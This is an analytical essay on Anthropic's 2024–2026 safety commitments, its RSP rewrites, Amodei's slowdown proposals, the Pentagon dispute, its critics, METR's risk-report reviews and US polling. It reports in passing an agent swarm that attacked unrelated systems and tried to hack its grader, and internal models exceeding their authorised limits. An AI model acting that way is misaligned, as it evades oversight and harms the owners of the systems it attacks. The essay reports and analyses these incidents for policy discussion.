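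Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. Version 2.0 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed one of the danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, conclude that this made all of the commitments conditional in principle. Yet in May 2025 Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That summary made the promise sound much firmer than it was.

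The promise did affect what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. In its revision log, it also admitted to small lapses, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. But also in May 2025, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, a change it described as minor.

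### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections among its own commitments but moved much of the rest to its recommendations for the industry, including security strong enough to keep state-backed hackers from stealing a model. It also dropped its general promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low.

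Anthropic kept some promises that depend on its competitors. These promises also depend on whether a model is "highly capable", meaning that it can compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the pace of 2018 to 2024.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
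| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
| One competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These promises leave a large gap because Anthropic has no duty under this appendix to delay if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic considers that situation likely enough to prepare for, although it acknowledged that the situation had "not yet arisen". It withdrew the broader promise before circumstances had tested it.

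In return, Anthropic promised to publish more. Every three to six months it must issue a Risk Report that covers all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies on rivals' conduct to justify going ahead, its board must approve the report, and so must its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that helps choose the board. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets nonbinding public goals. Version 3.0 required outside review only for significantly redacted Risk Reports that covered a highly capable model.

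Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its tests had become ambiguous. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. The second was that American politics had turned against regulation. The third was that some of the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company alone. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

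Underlying these reasons was Anthropic's argument that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the race to the top isn't about speed, because a company that must keep up to be useful has to move roughly as fast as its rivals.

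Williams and Freund report another justification, that under the old policy Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they think an honest account of its constraints is better than a promise it wouldn't keep. But they also point out that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable and then justifying going ahead will not have the same effect.

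Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. On 2 April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, though this does not oblige it to. Later that month it authorised the trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it adjusted its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and was still current in early December, keeps the appendix on competitors. Anthropic has also met some of its public goals. In October, almost three months early, it finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons filters, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

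### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Seven months after dropping the promise to pause, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second was what he called the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was minor, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

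Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He argued that current models are dangerous enough to need the time and capable enough for researchers to use it well.

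His plan had three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, as banks sometimes do with government supervisors. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Within days, leaders of some of the other largest AI companies joined the call for a slowdown, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

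The second essay, published on 30 November, proposed American legislation. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to mandatory independent testing and accept evaluators embedded in their companies. Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that became more capable without becoming correspondingly safer. Companies would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to build its successors. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

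These rules would burden Anthropic heavily, because the waiting period applies to whoever has just built a stronger model. A company using regulation to keep out newcomers would probably ask for different rules. Still, a company near the front may welcome a waiting period if it also slows rivals trying to overtake it.

Amodei announced several voluntary steps in the same essay:

- Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.
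- It postponed the general release of some advanced models because they had not met the standards it considered necessary, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026).
- It held back the full internal use of one model while testing continued.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. It calls this an experiment.

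He said no incident had prompted the training delay. The delay let Anthropic move staff into security and monitoring, and the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Fourteen days is about a sixth to a quarter of the waiting period that Amodei wants the law to impose. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate, as do other critics who want a complete stop. The six-week delay in training is more substantial. Amodei points out that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a delay of that length could use up much of a lead. Investors did not seem alarmed. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement,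 though they had fallen below their initial price the week before and may have risen for other reasons.

Anthropic chose to delay models that had not met its standards, which is roughly what the 2023 policy would have required. Outsiders can give it more credit for each delay because no published rule seems to have forced it. They also have less reason to expect another, because Anthropic can decide differently next time. Amodei still considers a full halt neither feasible nor desirable. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince him.

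### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's restraint has hurt it more visibly in its dealings with the American military. It had supplied Claude for classified work and, in July 2025, signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the Pentagon told its AI suppliers to permit any lawful use. Anthropic refused to lift two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

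Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. The day before the deadline, Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" do so. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a measure meant mainly for suppliers that foreign adversaries might control. The designation restricts military contractors' use of Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic's executives told a court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue that year.

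Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had based its designations on two laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The Next Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

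Anthropic's refusal to sign is a stronger costly signal than the delay in training. A company that didn't care about the limits could have signed, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. But Amodei supported most military uses of Claude and objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models were too unreliable to control them. The refusal also concerned how customers use AI, so it is only indirect evidence about whether Anthropic would stop building more capable models.

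Hegseth delivered his ultimatum to Amodei on 24 February, the day version 3.0 of the RSP took effect. The military limits came from Anthropic's terms of use and contracts, not from the RSP. Within one week, the company kept those limits at great expense and withdrew an RSP promise that might have become even more expensive to keep.

### Where Anthropic fits

Anthropic is the clearest example of a lab building AI in order to steer its development, since its founders gave that reason at the start and Amodei still gives it. It openly withdrew its promise to pause, publishing and explaining the change, and continued to recommend strong safeguards for the whole industry. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, it disputed how the norm applies to a company acting alone without disputing the norm's validity.

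The case for a concealed breach depends on what people believed before each change. Those who thought Anthropic would stay behind the frontier relied mostly on private conversations, and its written statements support only a weaker promise. The evidence about the pause is better because the wording is public. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it, even though the exception for competitors had been in the policy since 2024. Anthropic's defenders can answer that anyone could have read the exception, although it was in a footnote.

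## How rivals, officials, former staff and campaigners answered the AI labs

By the autumn of 2026, most of Anthropic's critics had fundamental objections. Some thought its warnings were false or inflated. Others believed the warnings but doubted that Anthropic did. Some accepted that it was sincere but thought that building AI carefully would not solve the problem. Evidence that would satisfy one group can be irrelevant to another. For example, proof that Amodei is frightened of AI would not show that his company makes it safer.

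### Warnings as a business strategy

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, responded on X to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of the systems the company was building. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending an industry's rules to suit one of its companies. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups.

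Amodei replied within days. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025), he complained of "inaccurate claims" and stressed how much he and the administration agreed on. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* adds that he promised his models had no political bias, which Sacks had also accused the company of. His best argument concerned SB 53, a California safety law that Anthropic had supported. The law's heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would do little to shut out start-ups. It could still suit a company that already published most of what it requires.

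In Paris that June, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie", as Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*. Huang had a commercial interest in the quarrel because Nvidia wanted to sell advanced chips to China and Amodei wanted Washington to restrict those sales.

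Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, goes further than either man. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate most of a spying campaign. When a US senator reacted with alarm, LeCun told him he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture" and who hoped to regulate freely downloadable models out of existence. LeCun doesn't think present-day AI threatens humanity, so he disputes the warning itself as well as the motive behind it, whereas Huang's jibe doesn't depend on whether the danger is real.

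The fullest reply came from outside the labs, in the blogger Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something about as bad, at 10 per cent or higher. He also found a 62-page record of an October 2013 conversation about the risks of superintelligence. Amodei took part, though he did not yet work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he hoped rival developers could be made to cooperate on safety.

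The 2013 conversation is hard to reconcile with the idea that Amodei invented the danger to sell Claude. The survey is weaker evidence, because researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer questions about it. Still, it shows that many people with nothing to sell share the fear.

None of this rules out regulatory capture, which can happen without anyone lying. A better test is which rules a company asks for, and on that test the charge gained unexpected support. After the press published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the bill's limits on the government's power to block a model looked like a choice to put business first. Mowshowitz writes about AI because he fears it, and he wanted stronger regulation, whereas Sacks had wanted less.

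By August 2026 Amodei was also answering critics who said that his warnings about lost jobs and concentrated power had stoked public hostility to AI. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reports that he conceded that AI firms "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" and thought "actually curing cancer" would be a better answer than softer language. He also endorsed a central regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers police themselves under government supervision. The critics' complaint suggests that Anthropic still had some credibility, since warnings that nobody believed were unlikely to turn people against the industry.

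Some officials accused Anthropic of saying too little. In July 2026 the company disclosed several cybersecurity incidents involving its models, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to ask for details. In a second letter, dated 2 September, Rep. Casar's office (2026) called Amodei's reply "insufficient". Casar complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he requested, had not fully answered most of his questions, and had not told him how often models used inside the company had exceeded their authorised limits. Anthropic's reluctance to share these details suggests that it was not trying to frighten the public to sell its products, since the incidents would have helped it do so.

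Suspicion of Anthropic's motives has also spread to China. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚* (2026), an article on Phoenix Television's website, asked whether AI safety was a fig leaf for making money. It then gave Amodei's denial at length, describing his costly decisions as self-harm that would give investors heart trouble. The article came from the technology press and does not indicate the Chinese government's views. Amodei refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control and presents this as a sacrifice for safety, but Chinese readers may see it more as taking sides.

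### Staff who left

Jacob Coxon's resignation reached far more people than any of these arguments. Coxon had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). He thought the two labs cared more about beating each other than about acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

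Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that other people had said much the same for years. But Coxon had seen the work from inside and gave up money to leave. He told Axios that he had quit two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, and Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon said. His post had more than 115 million views by the time Axios' *Scoop* (2026) appeared, a day after the announcement.

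Leaving when he did was a costly signal, because someone who thought AI risk was a marketing line would have waited until November. It shows that Coxon believes what he says, but not that he is right, and his colleagues who stayed have seen much of the same evidence. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), publicly put the risk of human extinction above 10 per cent within a decade. He judged the current models low-risk and kept his job. He and Coxon evidently agree on the size of the danger but disagree about whether a decent person should work at Anthropic.

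Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February, before Coxon left, with a letter warning of a world "in peril". NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* says he cited conflicts with the organisation's values. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, also left during 2026. At OpenAI, David Robinson, who had led the writing of the company's safety reports, quit by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it did slow down when it needed to.

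The argument over Coxon soon turned to who was promoting whom. In *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres described what appeared to be a coordinated effort to publicise the resignation. Two days later Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, made nearly the opposite complaint. His *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) says that industry insiders and political groups were spreading the idea that warnings about AI are a "psyop", though he concedes that well-funded groups also promote the warnings. Both could be right, because organised groups can promote sincere resignations as well as sincere doubts.

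On 8 October, Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. He shares the labs' fears about AI but rejects their remedy. His advice also undermines the race to the top, which relies on conscientious recruits to put pressure on the companies they turn down. If such people stopped applying, that pressure would disappear. The counterargument is that the labs would carry on with staff who worry less, and neither Bengio nor Amodei can test which effect would be larger.

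### Nathan Calvin's nine grievances

Nathan Calvin is chief strategy officer at Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. On 19 October, after Anthropic's head of federal affairs had defended the leaked bill, Calvin wrote that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. He listed nine things it had done in the past year and asked what sort of company it was. Amodei answered on X two days later, in a post that had more than 800,000 views by that afternoon, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sets out the list and summarises the reply:

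| Calvin's grievance | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. A team to design Anthropic's own chips | Ordinary business, begun before his call to slow down |
| 2. Deals for $500 billion of computing power | Ordinary business, begun before the call |
| 3. Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks | Ordinary business, begun before the call |
| 4. Huge use of computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business, begun before the call |
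| 5. RSP version 3, which dropped the promise to pause alone | Defended: the company needs flexibility |
| 6. A second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with nothing binding on models used internally | Defended: the company needs flexibility |
| 7. A letter telling Congress that a "misconfiguration" best explained Claude's hacking incidents, later walked back | Could have been handled better |
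| 8. The comment that "you can't do safety from second place" | Could have been handled better |
| 9. The draft federal bill | Could have been handled better |

Amodei's answer to the first four items is the least convincing. Every frontier lab buys chips and data centres, so those purchases are ordinary business. But the third and fourth items describe companies' use of AI to build better AI, which he had given in September as a main reason for slowing down. Anthropic started this work before his call, which explains why it was doing it in August but not why it should still be doing it in October.

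On the fifth and sixth items, Amodei and Calvin disagree about what a promise is for. Amodei wants room to respond to events that nobody foresaw in 2023. Calvin objects to that room because he thinks a commitment to pause is only worth having if it removes some of the company's freedom. A pledge can't tie a company's hands, in CSET's sense, if the company keeps that freedom.

Amodei took responsibility for the last three, although Mowshowitz reads him as saying that a company moving this fast should expect some mistakes. His November footnote supports the concession on the eighth item, because someone who thinks the race to the top can work from behind cannot also believe that safety is impossible from second place.

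He then offered nine items of his own, all from the same year and all, he said, commercially costly:

- supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and arguing for a stronger version than the one that passed
- filters against biological weapons so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point against Claude
- keeping its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June, until it had better safeguards against hacking
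- publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay with proposals for regulation
- refusing the Pentagon's terms
- supporting limits on chip exports to China
- refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control
- publishing long reports on its models and their risks
- giving 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund

Amodei admitted that a cynic could find an ulterior motive for every one of these. Some are harder to explain that way than others. Export controls weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so a company with no interest in safety might support them too, and essays and reports cost little to produce. The Pentagon refusal, however, put billions of dollars at risk. Anthropic also lost sales and competitive position by delaying Mythos, and Amodei said the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But Calvin's complaint was about the company's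 own research, and keeping a model from customers need not slow that.

Amodei thought his list far outweighed Calvin's, but the two can't really be weighed against each other. Anthropic's sacrifices are evidence that it means well, but if it is dangerous for Claude to lead a quarter of the work on its successors, they don't make that any less worrying. Calvin also posed a harder test, which the Phoenix article picked up. If OpenAI had done the same nine things, wouldn't Anthropic's staff have treated them as proof that it cared only about winning? Amodei's nine acts are relevant to that question because a company with a record of sacrifice has earned a more charitable reading, though only up to a point.

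### What METR could check

Most of these disputes are about motives, which outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, however, made the factual claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July. The evaluation group METR reviewed that part of the report. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities and only a little to the company's safeguards or training.

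Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the section's reasoning "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

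The review was fairly light, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or blacked out any passage, but it did neither. METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a document appear a month before a stock-market listing, though a veto would also have looked terrible if it had leaked.

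METR had much more access for its next review, published on 5 November, which covered the danger that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can control. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low. It also thinks it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

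This time Anthropic used its right to redact, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is sound on safety grounds and would be equally sound on commercial grounds, so the redactions reveal little about Anthropic's motive. The public has to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of this evidence. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure about it.

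METR's findings count against the theory that Anthropic exaggerates danger to advertise its products. METR faulted the company for being too reassuring, saying that its safety case was weaker than it looked and that an alarm may have been due in July. The findings also give Anthropic's other critics stronger grounds than suspicion. If a company says its models are safe enough and an evaluator it invited finds its reasons inadequate, the company has a credibility problem separate from any hypocrisy.

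### The MisAnthropic Statement

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that Anthropic does not act on its stated beliefs. The argument can start from Amodei's own premises. If a company thinks its technology might kill everyone, and builds it only because others will build it anyway, it should want almost nothing more than for somebody to stop them all, and it should lobby for that. Amodei still opposes a halt, partly because he thinks careful work can make the risk very small. If he is right, his conduct matches his beliefs, and Soares, who thinks nobody knows how to build superhuman AI safely, is disputing the beliefs themselves.

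Soares was among the first to sign the MisAnthropic Statement, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories say Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself, "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". Frank (2026) reports in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* that about 430 people had signed by the following evening.

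The charge of racing has good support. METR had found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and the contradiction is plain in the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the center's further point that Anthropic describes self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. A company selling shares has to tell investors what it is good at, but it is awkward when one of those strengths is something the company wants the law to slow down.

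"Quietly" is an unfair description of the largest change, because Anthropic explained version 3 of the RSP publicly and has marked-up comparisons of its revisions on its website. The word fits better with the narrowing of its security standard in May 2025, which the company described as minor. The signatories don't say what a safe AI company would look like, or whether one exists.

The introduction to *The MisAnthropic Statement* explains why it singles out Anthropic. It acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but says Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and profits from that reputation. This is almost exactly a hypocrisy cost, since hundreds of people publicly condemned Anthropic for conduct it shares with its competitors, because it had claimed to be better than they are.

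The signatories are an unusual mix. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said, "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything." Soares signed, as did Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the leaders of PauseAI, who want AI development stopped. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and the programmer George Hotz. The list also includes three Fields Medal winners, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, several novelists and a former prime minister of Nepal. Johnston and Torres, who had disagreed in September about who was manipulating whom, both signed.

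A few of those who responded had competing interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which Hendrycks has advised, and Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes the kind of open models that strict regulation might restrict. But rivalry can't explain the responses from philosophers and mathematicians.

Schaefer and Jeffers's observation about smokers explains the coalition better. People can resent a hypocrite without caring about the norm, so Verdon and Soares can make the charge of hypocrisy together. The statement attributes to Anthropic the claim that self-improving AI could escape human control ("Anthropic warns"), so an accelerationist can sign it without believing the warning. It also proposes no law, pause or limit on anyone, and asks readers only to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power. Millar thought that people who accuse an advocate of hypocrisy implicitly endorse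 the advocate's principle. The signatories avoided doing so, but as a result their statement does little for the norm.

In his November essay, published twelve days later, Amodei proposed legal limits on self-improving AI. Whether or not he had the statement in mind, this was a more useful reply to its first sentence than defending his motives again.

### Critics who share the fear

Some of Anthropic's harshest critics do not share its concern about AI. LeCun and Sacks accuse it of frightening people for gain, a charge as damaging as any Soares has made. People who fear AI have made the more detailed case against the company, but their objections differ. Coxon and Bengio doubt that the leading labs are suitable places to reduce the danger. Calvin mostly wants Anthropic to keep its word and lobby for stronger rules. Mowshowitz thinks the company may be the best of the available labs and still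 not nearly good enough.

This differs from what the climate experiments suggest, since Niella and colleagues found that supporters of climate policy minded hypocrisy less than opponents did. Committed campaigners may behave differently from ordinary sympathisers because they read the policies and notice when a clause is removed. Some had also worked at Anthropic or defended it to others, so they had more reason to feel let down. Many of their complaints would stand even if Anthropic had never claimed to be careful, because they think what it is building could kill people.

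Goodwill from a costly act seems to have been mostly limited to the issue that earned it. After the Pentagon standoff in February, Nonzero's *Dario Amodei Isn't the Hero We Need* described Amodei as a hero to civil libertarians, anti-militarists and the AI safety community. By November, much of the AI safety community was on the MisAnthropic list, along with Robert Wright, the journalist who heads the Nonzero Foundation. Amodei's refusal in the standoff had shown that he would give up money over how armies use Claude, but they wanted to know whether he would also give up the lead in AI.

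Amodei treats these critics differently from his rivals. He called Huang's accusation a lie, but thanked Calvin for his scrutiny and conceded a third of his complaints. Six weeks later he announced the training delay and the 14-day limit on using new models in research, a modest step towards addressing Calvin's third and fourth complaints. He did not credit his critics for either decision, and he may have been planning both since September.

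## What opinion polls and customers show

Most Americans knew too little about Anthropic to follow its argument with critics like Calvin. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a survey of 2,187 registered voters in March 2026, two weeks after the Pentagon dispute came to a head. Only 47 per cent had heard of Anthropic, compared with 74 per cent for OpenAI and 96 per cent for Google. Polls about AI companies therefore mostly measure what people think of the industry, and rarely what they think of one lab's promises.

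### Belief in the warning

In a September 2026 Politico poll of more than 2,000 American adults, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 17 per cent were "almost certain" that it could, while 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none. The share who saw at least a moderate chance was only modestly higher among Kamala Harris's voters (70 per cent) than among Trump's (60 per cent).

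Only 26 per cent of the public agreed with Sacks and others that AI leaders were giving these warnings as a marketing stunt. Landymore doesn't say what the other 74 per cent answered, and some of them may have been unsure or suspected a different selfish motive.

The number of people who say AI threatens humanity's survival depends heavily on the question. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters said AI was *likely* to drive humanity extinct, in a poll for the magazine The Argument taken between 29 May and 3 June. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten could easily say yes to Politico and no to The Argument. Opinion may also have shifted after The Argument's poll, since Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown both came in September. Only 6 per cent of The Argument's respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues, so most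 of those who thought extinction likely did not name it.

More people seem to think the companies say too little about the risks than think the warnings are a stunt. In May the polling firm Morning Consult showed 1,048 adults a list of statements about American AI companies. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) found that 33 per cent agreed the companies "dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks", and only 13 per cent agreed they were upfront about them. A person could hold both complaints without contradiction, for instance by thinking that the companies talk up extinction to distract from lost jobs.

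### Distrust of the people who give it

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 45 per cent of American adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29 per cent trusted them "not so much". But 86 per cent wanted to make the companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 47 per cent chose slowing down and 30 per cent chose stopping until the systems' safety can be evaluated.

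Many respondents must hold more than one of these views. If 74 per cent distrust the leaders and 86 per cent support the standards, at least 60 per cent of the sample must do both (74 + 86 − 100). By the same arithmetic, at least 51 per cent both distrust the leaders and want AI slowed or stopped.

Other polls that autumn found support for a slower pace. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Politico found more support for stopping, with 48 per cent agreeing that AI was advanced enough to justify an outright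 pause.

Between 23 March and 3 April, the consultancy Slingshot Strategies showed survey respondents Elon Musk's claim that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads and asked whether they trusted him. Its *Focus Poll* (2026) reports that the warning "landed with many respondents", but that a majority did not trust Musk to manage the risk. This is a clear example of a warning being taken more seriously than the person who gave it, though many Americans have strong opinions about Musk that have nothing to do with AI.

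Among Americans, belief in the danger and support for limits are both high, while trust in the people giving the warning is low. If the strong claim about norm advocates were right, we would expect belief and support to fall along with trust. People can consistently accept a warning while distrusting the person who gives it. Anyone who thinks a product might kill them has good reason to distrust its seller, and a better reason to want someone else to inspect it.

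But people could have learned to fear AI from journalists, independent scientists or films rather than from the labs. They also distrusted the industry by August 2023, when a YouGov poll cited by the campaign group Public Citizen found that 82 per cent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves and 72 per cent preferred to slow AI down. Anthropic published its first RSP the following month, so that distrust can't be a reaction to anything the company later did with the policy.

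### Amodei and the missing "don't know"

The most awkward result for Anthropic is from an August 2026 survey by CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab, in which 75 per cent of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Amodei to act responsibly on AI, according to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports slightly lower figures for Mark Zuckerberg (71 per cent), Musk (70) and Altman (69). Amodei talks about responsibility more than the other three, and this seems to have made young people trust him less.

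Unfamiliarity is a more likely explanation. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) gives the share of respondents who trusted each man, and for Amodei and Altman trust and distrust add up to almost exactly 100 per cent. Respondents apparently could not answer "don't know", or very few did. Anyone who had never heard of Amodei would probably have picked "don't trust".

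In April the polling firm Verasight let 2,000 adults say that they didn't know who an executive was. Half of them chose that answer for Amodei, according to Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026). Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) puts the figure for Altman at 31 per cent. Leaving out everyone who was unfamiliar or neutral reverses the order of the two men:

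| | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Trust him to act responsibly on AI (ages 18–34, August) | 24% | 31% |
| Not familiar with him (all adults, April) | 50% | 31% |
| Favourable view (all adults, April) | 12% | 18% |
| Unfavourable view (all adults, April) | 13% | 28% |
| Favourable share of those with a view either way | 48% | 39% |

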